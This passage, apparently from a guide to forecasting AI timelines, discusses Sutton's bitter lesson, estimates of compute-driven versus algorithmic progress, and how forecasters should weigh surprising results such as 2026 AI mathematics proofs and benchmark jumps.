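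Checking which method is ahead each year doesn't help much either. The hand-designed method leads for five years and then loses its lead for good. This looks like a sudden breakthrough, even though both lines are straight and there were no new ideas. The gap between the methods gives earlier warning, since it has fallen from 30 points to 12 by the third year.

The crossover date is also sensitive to the inputs. If the general method gains 3 points per doubling instead of 4, it needs 15 doublings, or seven and a half years. If compute growth slows to one doubling a year after the third year, the crossover comes in the seventh year. If the general method stops improving at 65, it never catches up. Forecasters can estimate the gain per doubling on a benchmark from past models, but most milestones in AI timelines have no comparable measurement.

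### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go programs improved as their designers removed human knowledge. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of expert games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games or hand-made features, and was stronger than any earlier version. Its design was also simpler. AlphaGo had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, with a simpler search that evaluated positions without playing games out to the end.

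AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved, reaching a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as evidence in a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky recalled it in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of each subject and on special-purpose parts from many companies, and doubted that a system's basic design, or architecture, mattered much. Yudkowsky thought it mattered a great deal.

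The result favoured Yudkowsky's side, but he still had to revise his view. He wrote that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's 2017 post, applying much of the same reasoning to OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which in his view had beaten many specialised programs with a simple standard design and a lot of compute.

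Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's reading of progress in Go. In *How Different AGI Software*, he argued that large single advances are rare and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, usually made during detailed practice. Progress in one game can't settle a claim about innovation in general. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn to play it well. Running a hospital is different from Go because a program can't practise it millions of times overnight and get an exact score each time.

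AlphaGo Zero also depended on a new training algorithm that used search inside the training loop. DeepMind's researchers left out their knowledge of Go but relied on a good deal of knowledge about how to make programs learn. The result is better evidence that AI can do without human expertise in a subject than that it can do without new research ideas.

### Controlled comparisons

In historical cases like these, many things changed at once. Researchers can use controlled experiments to separate the effect of a system's design from the effects of the effort and compute that went into it, and they have often found that complicated designs improve performance less than their inventors thought.

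*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of this evidence from work on language models. Before 2017, the leading design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time. A 2016 study found that many proposed variations on the LSTM brought little benefit, and a 2017 study found that single-layer versions were competitive at about 10 million parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). More recently, a 2025 study found that with the right settings, a basic training procedure called stochastic gradient descent performs nearly as well on current language models as a more elaborate one called Adam. Researchers had long believed that the basic procedure was inherently worse for these models. In such cases, part of the newer method's apparent advantage had come from poor tuning of the old one.

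Researchers have since run similar comparisons on AI agents that do machine learning research. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 18 research tasks that required improving existing code. Every agent used the same language model, the same code editor and a limit of 100 experiments, so differences in their results came from how each agent decided what to try next. The score was the improvement on a held-out test, as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible results.

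The simplest agent, Autoresearch, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the result improves. Computer scientists call this greedy hill climbing, because it never accepts a worse result to reach a better one later. It scored 0.192. The most complicated agent, The AI Scientist v2, works through four stages, explores a branching tree of possible experiments and keeps a journal of what it has learned. It scored 0.193. The other four agents scored between 0.132 and 0.178, and the one whose search method had the strongest theoretical basis came last.

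A difference of 0.001 is negligible, because results varied widely between tasks and between runs of the same task. Although the averages were close, the hill climber came first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth on tasks where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with hill climbing and explores more widely once it stops making progress, which scored 0.208. They tested it on the same tasks that gave them the idea, so its lead may shrink on new ones. But the result suggests that some extra complexity helps when the simple method gets stuck.

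*FML-bench* tests only part of Sutton's argument. It shows that a simple strategy can match a complicated one with the same model and number of experiments, but Sutton claims that simple methods gain more as resources grow. *SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. The researchers used language models to write rules of thumb for hard planning problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They ran ten models of different strengths in four frameworks, the programs that control a model's steps, and measured how quickly each framework's results improved as the model got stronger.

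On the route-finding problem, performance rose by 2.19 units per unit of model ability in SimpleEvol, the paper's own minimal framework, and by 0.82 in ReEvo, the most elaborate. The other two frameworks fell in between, with the simpler one ahead, and a delivery-planning problem produced the same ranking. But the performance score is roughly one divided by the remaining error, so cutting an error from 10% to 5% raises the score twice as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%. This exaggerates the slope for whichever framework already has the smallest errors. SimpleEvol still does better when the errors are compared directly. With GPT-5-mini on routes through 50 cities, its solutions were 4.8% longer than the reference solutions, compared with 8.0% for ReEvo.

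SimpleEvol also depends on some design choices. Zhu and colleagues left out most of the usual components but kept a few that mattered. When they stopped it from keeping its best solution so far, its average error on 50-city routes with a weaker model rose from 10.0% to 14.6%. Removing its periodic summaries of earlier attempts also made it worse.

### How far the lesson holds

The winning systems in Sutton's examples contain more human knowledge than his essay suggests. Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider, points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, judged chess positions using about 8,000 features. Many of them came from experts' knowledge of chess, and one rule about rooks and pawns was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue also examined around 200 million positions a second, and Nielsen calls it a hybrid of expert knowledge and fast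 search. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, taught itself chess and Go. Nielsen guesses, without claiming any evidence, that its general approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

If he is right, a forecaster in 1990 who expected pure self-play to produce the first program to beat the world champion would have predicted too late a date. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which Nielsen complains could mean in five years or in a hundred. In the crossover example, the hand-designed method is the better choice for the first five years and would reach a 65-point milestone first.

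Modern neural networks also reflect human design choices. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. This builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and the methods for training it.

AI agents that design AI methods still rely heavily on such choices. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set six agents to work on six machine learning tasks, with and without access to a collection of research papers. The agents matched or beat the best published human result in 10 of 72 cases, eight of them on a single task. Of the methods they designed, 96.8% stayed within the range of options human researchers had already explored, and nearly half were the same in outline as an existing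 human method. Each agent had only a day on one graphics processor, which left little room for originality. Still, the results don't show that a general method that recombines human discoveries could have done without them.

Sutton also describes four fields in which general methods won without counting the general methods that researchers scaled up and abandoned. His list would look the same whether such methods had won four contests out of five or four out of forty. Nielsen offers some counterexamples. In factoring large whole numbers, he argues, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster computers. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Excluding factoring because it isn't AI could make Sutton's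 lesson true by definition, if "AI" came to mean only the problems on which human understanding has failed.

People also tend to decide which method was the simple one after it has won. The original AlphaGo looked like a victory for general learning over hand-written Go knowledge, but a year later it looked cumbersome beside AlphaGo Zero. To use the lesson, a forecaster has to say in advance which current method counts as the simple one. Zhu and colleagues tried to make simplicity measurable with an index that adds up a framework's components, the different ways it uses a language model, and the logarithm of the number of times it calls one. An explicit index is an improvement, though they designed both the index and the framework that scores best on it.

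Sutton is unsure whether language models fit this pattern. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that search and learning, which researchers once called weak methods, had "just totally won". But he also said that language models, though they exploit huge amounts of computation, are "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that such systems could start from a language model. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later had also been possible in earlier cases, but had always turned out badly in practice.

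Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has also said that researchers have no good automatic methods for making what a system learns in one situation carry over well to another. He therefore thinks something important is missing from current AI. Someone can believe that general methods will win without believing that the current general method is the right one. The rapid progress on FrontierMath since then doesn't refute him, because he had distinguished mathematics, which involves working out consequences, from the physical world, where a system has to learn how things behave by acting. Systems that performed more reliably in unfamiliar jobs and retained what they learned from one day to the next would count against his view.

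Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also expects new ideas to matter more. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, followed by another age of research from 2026. Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next.

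### How much progress came from scale

Researchers have tried to measure how much recent progress came from compute and how much from better methods. They usually define algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance level. If a new method gets the same score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying the growth in efficiency by the growth in actual compute gives the growth in "effective compute", which *From AGI to ASI* puts at about tenfold a year.

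Estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling price of using AI models, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only about 1.6-fold when he holds training data and model size fixed. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

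These figures differ in what they measure. A small company that trains its model on a larger model's answers can match last year's best performance very cheaply, which counts as rapid progress in MIRI's estimate but doesn't directly advance the frontier. A forecaster who multiplies the highest efficiency figure by the growth in compute may therefore be using the speed at which followers catch up to predict when a new milestone will first be reached.

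Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach a given level of performance. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy level and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They extended the trend to 2023 training budgets and estimated a gain of about 350 times for an early style of transformer. As in the crossover example, the transformer gains more than the LSTM from each doubling of compute.

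A single discovery can look like a steady stream of discoveries if its advantage grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this can mislead someone who measures progress from an older design. Researchers switched to the transformer once, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as they bought more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one hypothetical series of models would show efficiency gains of 63% a year against an LSTM and none against a standard transformer. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. The many smaller improvements they tested together raised efficiency less than tenfold.

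Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that their estimate extrapolates the results of small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also ran no experiments on training data, which he thinks accounts for much of the measured progress.

An experiment on data supports him, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a typical public training recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They think the recipes matter more than this suggests, because much of the research went into preventing failures in very large training runs. Such improvements save little compute in a small experiment, but companies couldn't have used the extra compute without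 them.

Compute seems to have mattered most for the most capable models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and attributes 80–90% of frontier performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to training compute. The compute used to train the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry became about 7.5 times as efficient. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50, and some companies were consistently better than others at making small models.

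That study ends just as a new source of progress was becoming important. Its measure of compute covers a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, but leaves out most of what companies now do after that initial training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks, according to an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Ho also points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. So the 80–90% figure describes frontier progress up to early 2025 and may be too high for the progress that has surprised forecasters since.

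Even the past contributions of compute and software are uncertain. The two improved together, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, so an estimate can credit software with gains that were possible only because compute was growing. Comparing large and small models released at the same time helps separate the two, but companies with the most compute may also have the best data and researchers. Mertens and colleagues account for differences between companies, though not for one company improving faster than its rivals.

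### What changes in a timeline

The history gives a forecaster reason to put less probability on a milestone having to wait for a missing insight. Suppose someone forecasting a milestone by 2035 starts with a 60% probability that it needs a major new idea. They give it a 20% chance of arriving in time if so and a 60% chance if more compute and ordinary improvements are enough. The overall probability is

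0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%

If the evidence persuades them to lower the first figure from 60% to 40%, the overall probability rises to 44%. The increase is real but modest, because new ideas sometimes arrive quickly and scaling sometimes takes longer than expected.

Needing a new idea may also delay progress less than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in small experiments, so the next important idea might already exist in a paper that nobody has tested with enough compute. For the same reason, researchers may need a lot of compute to recognise it.

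The revised forecast depends more on compute growth than the original did. If growth slows, and the chance of success without a new idea falls from 60% to 40%, the revised forecast drops from 44% to 32%, which is below the original 36%. The original forecast would have dropped less, to 28%. Slower growth could also hold back algorithmic progress, since some of the best methods produce gains only at large scale. Someone who accepts Sutton's argument should therefore closely watch chips, electricity and funding.

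For now, spending on compute is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Two more years of fourfold growth would take that to around $640 billion a year, so anyone forecasting that the trend will last much longer needs to explain who will pay for it.

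Sutton's argument doesn't give a date by itself. To calculate one, as in the crossover example, a forecaster would also need to know how far current systems are from the milestone and how much closer each doubling of compute brings them. The argument also can't show whether language models are the method that will keep improving until it reaches the milestone.

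## Judging how large a surprise is and what it is evidence for

A forecaster who accepts that general methods often win still has to interpret each new result. When an AI model does something years earlier than expected, progress across AI may be faster than expected, or the task may have been easier than people thought. Before deciding which, the forecaster should find out how early the result was.

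### Measuring the surprise

In the spring of 2025, Simon Skade forecast when AI would reach a rating of 4000 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. His 10th percentile was nine months away, his median two and a half years and his 90th percentile eleven and a half years. About six months later, an OpenAI model won the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. In *I updated my timelines*, Skade treats that win as roughly equivalent to a 4000 rating. If he is right, he had given the result less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

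Some forecasts are too loose for percentiles, so Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, used pairs of tasks instead. In January 2026 she named an easier task in each of five areas that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. At those odds, AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. She scored them on August 13 for her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel, and it had arguably managed one of the harder tasks, a publishable mathematics paper. That is close to her forecast for the whole year, with four and a half months left. She estimates that AI is reaching the milestones 30% to 50%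 faster than she predicted, which is a real but modest surprise.

Benchmark scores need a scale of their own, because percentage points make early progress look negligible. The usual choice is log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. A rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71 on this scale and a rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81, so the two are nearly the same size. A rise from 10% to 12% covers as many points as the rise from 2% to 4%, but it is only 0.20.

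The log-odds scale suits benchmarks because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Suppose the best score starts at 2% and gains 0.8 in log-odds each year. The yearly scores will be 2%, 4%, 9%, 18%, 33%, 53% and 71%. Someone counting percentage points would see two slow years followed by an acceleration, although the pace in log-odds never changed.

Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, and near either end, a change of a couple of questions can look like a large jump. They also require a score with a fixed minimum and maximum, which forecasters sometimes forget to check. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert, Epoch AI estimated that the highest possible average was about 1.82, and some respondents to AI Digest's survey had forecast higher scores than that.

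A surprising score sometimes reflects a change in the test more than a change in the model. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both scores are genuine, and the higher one is evidence of what the model can do with suitable tools. But someone who had forecast 70.3% on the standard setup and compared that with the 100% would mistake the difference in setup for nearly 30 points of progress.

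Starting from an outdated score causes a similar error. Some people who forecast SWE-bench Verified for AI Digest seem to have reasoned from 55%, the best score before OpenAI announced o3, which scored 71.7%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, a gain of 1.24 in log-odds from 55% but only 0.51 from 71.7%. So more than half of the apparent progress had happened before 2025 began.

Contamination is harder to detect. If a model saw the answers to a test during training, a high score shows only that it memorised them. Cotra tried to limit this by specifying Slay the Spire 2 in her forecast, since there is probably much more to memorise about the original game.

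### When a second model beats expectations

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt explains why he moved to much shorter timelines in February and March 2026. He raised his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to perhaps 26%. By full automation, he means that firing all the humans would slow the work by only about 5%.

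Part of his reasoning was that successive models beat his expectations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both far exceeded them, but this alone didn't change his view much, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6, and probably the next two versions of Codex, beat his expectations again.

A made-up example shows why the second surprise matters. Suppose that one model in five shows a jump this large at the old pace of progress, and one in two does at a faster pace. A forecaster who gives the faster pace a 20% chance should raise it to 38% after one such model and to 61% after two. The second update is justified only if the forecaster has already raised expectations to account for the first model, as Greenblatt did. Otherwise a single jump counts twice, because a model built on a strong predecessor will beat the original forecast even if progress has not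 sped up further.

Greenblatt also had evidence against shorter timelines. He found that AI models' judgement was poor in many areas and was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. They did "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research projects. His move from 15% to 26% takes both kinds of evidence into account. It doubles the odds, so everything he learned in those months had a combined likelihood ratio of about 2. He adds that his numbers aren't very stable, and that he had moved back towards longer timelines in the previous week just by thinking about it.

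### Rival explanations

Once the forecaster rules out an error in the forecast or the starting score, at least five explanations remain, and each implies a different prediction about what will happen next.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI is progressing faster in general | Results also beat forecasts in areas that developers did not target |
| The task needed less general ability than people thought | The same model stays weak at other tasks that supposedly need the same ability |
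| The task was easy to check | Models do much worse on tasks that take people just as long but have no cheap automatic check |
| Spending rose in a way that companies can't repeat | The gain shrinks at a fixed cost per task, and progress slows when spending levels off |
| The measurement was wrong | The gain shrinks on fresh questions or on the standard setup |

A surprise can have more than one explanation. Skade concluded from the programming contest that AI was improving faster than he had expected and also that competitive programming required less general intelligence than he had expected. The first is a reason to forecast AGI sooner, and the second is a reason to forecast it later. He still cut his median for AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of the sun's energy, from 12 years to 3.3, partly for other reasons. One reader objected that beating humans at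 a task is no longer any evidence, since AlphaZero did it years ago. Skade answered that he had to update because he had given the result a low probability.

Cotra's scores are useful here because they cover several kinds of work. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, playing and designing games were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. She found no documented case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and she is confident that it hasn't organised a wedding, since people would pay for that and she would have heard about it. If progress had sped up evenly, logistics should have been ahead too. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work. Partly for that reason, she doesn't automatically raise her probabilities for larger milestones when smaller ones arrive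 early.

Gains that come from spending more per task can look like a trend, but they have a limit. Suppose a model used $10 of computation on a task last year and $100 this year, and a person would charge $1,000. Spending can rise tenfold only once more before the AI costs as much as the person. Greenblatt had expected slower progress in 2026 partly because he thought some of 2025's gains came from higher spending per task, and some from easy early improvements in reinforcement learning. He still thinks both factors matter, but less than he once did. Comparing models at the same cost per task would show how much of a gain came from spending, but published scores often leave the cost out.

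### Why easily checked tasks are different

Greenblatt was most wrong about software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy to check. He had expected the 50% time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By March 2026 he thought it was around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. He estimated the horizon itself at between a month and several years, if the AI could spend about as much as the human work would cost. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

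A model can do this because it can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat for as long as someone pays for it. Bad decisions can usually be fixed because a later round of testing exposes them. On a task without such tests, the model may not detect a mistake and may build all its later work on it.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and the models needed occasional nudges to keep going. He judged that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. He also gave them a hard AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised. This task was just as easy to check, but the models made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on it. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were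 bad at choosing which ideas to pursue.

These are one researcher's estimates of his own projects, and he hasn't said what the software was. The contrast still suggests that easy checking helps most when a model can also make progress in small steps. Some software, such as programs that run across many machines at once, is hard to build in small steps even with good tests.

When work is easy to check, AI companies can use the checks to train models, and models can use them while they work. Greenblatt thinks the second use matters more than he had realised. He thinks the gap in performance is much larger between tasks a model can check for itself and tasks only its trainers can check than between tasks only its trainers can check and tasks nobody can check easily. If he is right, a company can't close most of the overall gap just by finding a way to grade harder work during training.

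Little of today's AI research fits the easy category. Experiments can be very expensive, and researchers need judgement to choose them and interpret the results. Greenblatt expects models that are excellent only at the easy tasks to speed up research moderately before companies run into another bottleneck. He shortened his timelines anyway, partly because he hadn't thought AI could do such large projects by then, and its success at them is some evidence about its general ability. He also thinks that fast engineers with mediocre judgement would help AI companies a lot, and that AI models may soon resemble them.

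### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest recent case of a very large surprise that was easy to check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the six months in which most of the results came. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem about points in the plane. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI released 706 more results in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and another of the seven.

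Hardly anyone had forecast this. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces a late-2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, as Todd reports. Respondents to the same survey a year earlier had put it 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The later date may be due to chance, because the organisers send most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

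| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Median of about 2050 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Late 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 60% by 2040, counting substantial help from AI |
| Todd | Before the proofs | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus users | June 2026 | Median of December 2035, under strict conditions |
| Superforecasters | Autumn 2026 | 10% for another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 |

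The experts' forecasts varied widely around the LEAP figure from Murphy and colleagues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. The same proof should have surprised those two groups by very different amounts.

If the chance of success were the same every year and reached 50% after 30 years, it would be about 4% by September 2026 and 7% by December 2027. This gives a rough idea of how surprised the 2024 respondents should have been. Todd's forecast was also 7%, even though he thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The historical record would have led to a similar forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* mentions that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, and one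 in the 25 years since the prizes began is about 4% a year. Todd's forecast was therefore no higher than someone might have given by ignoring AI.

He says this is partly because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights.

Other forecasts were closer. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%. On *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), the site's users put it at 38% in November 2025. Multiplying the two gives about a 22% chance that AI solves one before 2028. This estimate is crude, since different groups answered the two questions and the questions aren't independent, but it is three times Todd's figure.

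The exact wording of these forecasts also matters when scoring them. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that an AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so his proof may never count. Cotra had a similar problem with her forecast about AI writing a publishable paper. AI had found important proofs by August, but several people told her it still couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had met the forecast "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

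The Riemann proof surprised forecasters even after the Navier–Stokes result. Superforecasters who knew about that result gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus forecast had moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 just before the announcement. He thinks the crowd really expected a proof somewhat before 2035, because many users don't update their forecasts, but nowhere near as early as 2026.

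Measurement error can't explain the result. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Claude can't have memorised the proof either, because nobody had published it.

Selection is a better objection to the earlier results than to the Riemann hypothesis result. A company that tries its model on thousands of open problems will solve the ones that happen to suit the model, which may not be the ones that required the most ability. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that this was a reasonable doubt until November. But people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the result that would show AI was becoming dangerous, so nobody could have picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. They could still have been wrong that solving it required general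 intelligence.

Easy checking remains a strong explanation, since a formal proof is about as easy to check as any intellectual work can be. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Greenblatt's breakdown of AI research suggests a slower path, because many of the tests in that research are expensive or need interpretation. Both would expect further rapid progress in mathematics, so more theorems won't settle the disagreement. If AI became much better at choosing and interpreting expensive experiments, that would favour Yudkowsky's view.

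The proof does weaken one part of the case for long timelines. Greenblatt had found AI strongest where no new ideas were needed, and Todd had doubted that it would soon have new insights. Alpöge credits Claude with several of the ideas that made the argument work, including one he expected to astonish other mathematicians. This makes it hard to argue that AI can't produce new ideas, at least in a field where it can quickly find out whether they are good.

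Williams leaves open whether the ability extends much further. AI might be close to superintelligence, or it might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Someone who thinks it does extend can look for separate evidence in the other field. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters because they seemed poor at producing original insights. The mathematics results removed that reason for doubt. But he didn't have to infer the models' forecasting ability from theorems, because he could also see forecasting programs holding five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament.

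Traders seem to have inferred a great deal from the Riemann proof. They had given a 5% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, before 2028. Within about a week the price was above 50%, which multiplied the odds by at least 19. If the proof was the only reason, traders must have thought it at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved by then as in one where it isn't. Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, but he also thinks 5% had been too low. If he is right about that, part of the jump corrected an old mistake.

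### Choosing a probability after the event

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then AI proves the Riemann hypothesis. She decides that the proof had a 50% chance of happening by now if AGI is that close, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56%

But perhaps AI was always likely to master proofs long before most other work. If she replaces the 10% with 30%, the answer falls to 29%, so her probability rises by less than half instead of nearly tripling.

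She has to choose between 10% and 30% after learning about the proof, when it is easy to find reasons why AI was bound to succeed at mathematics early. Someone attached to long timelines will find 30% natural, while a forecaster who has been predicting AGI for years may think even 10% is too high.

Her earlier forecasts can limit her choice of conditional probabilities. Weighted 20% and 80% to match her prior, the two must average to the overall chance she gave the proof beforehand. The pair 50% and 10% implies an overall chance of 18%, while 50% and 30% implies 34%. If she had written down 7%, she can't honestly use either pair. She could still choose between pairs that are consistent with 7% but give different answers. The pair 19% and 4% raises her 20% to 54%, while 11% and 6% raises it to 31%. To remove that freedom, she would have to record both conditional probabilities before the next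 result. For a result that has already happened, she can only show the answer under each choice.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. In effect, he put the chance of superhuman chess without general intelligence close to zero. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue took a game from Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

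Hofstadter was right to change his mind, even though it looks like moving the goalposts. Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, and its designers could explain how its search worked. Learning this justified raising the probability.

A sceptic about the Riemann proof needs the same kind of evidence, which is harder to find here. Claude also writes software, finishes video games and discusses poetry, so nobody can dismiss it as a machine for proving theorems. The sceptic can point to the weddings and to the poor judgement that Greenblatt found, which are evidence if they persist. Hofstadter no longer finds such failures very reassuring. In a 2023 interview, he said that progress in language models had undermined some of his core beliefs about AI.

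### Whether better scores mean more useful AI

Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, had a median of about 2031 for AGI when he discussed the question, while Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

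People on Lifland's side of the argument see an unexpected jump in scores as a reason to expect AGI sooner. People on Erdil's side think such jumps might be about as likely whether AGI is near or far. If the chance of a jump were 50% when AGI is near and 45% when it is far, seeing one would raise a 20% probability that AGI is near to only 22%. Someone who thinks this way can leave their forecast almost unchanged without ignoring the evidence, but they should be able to name another result that would change it.

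Real work differs from benchmark tasks in ways that support Erdil's view. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench was designed to track AI research, yet its tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel. Researchers at an AI company deal with millions of lines of code, so a model could do very well on RE-Bench without being able to automate their jobs. Greenblatt's observations about slow progress in judgement also support Erdil's view, because many benchmarks don't test judgement.

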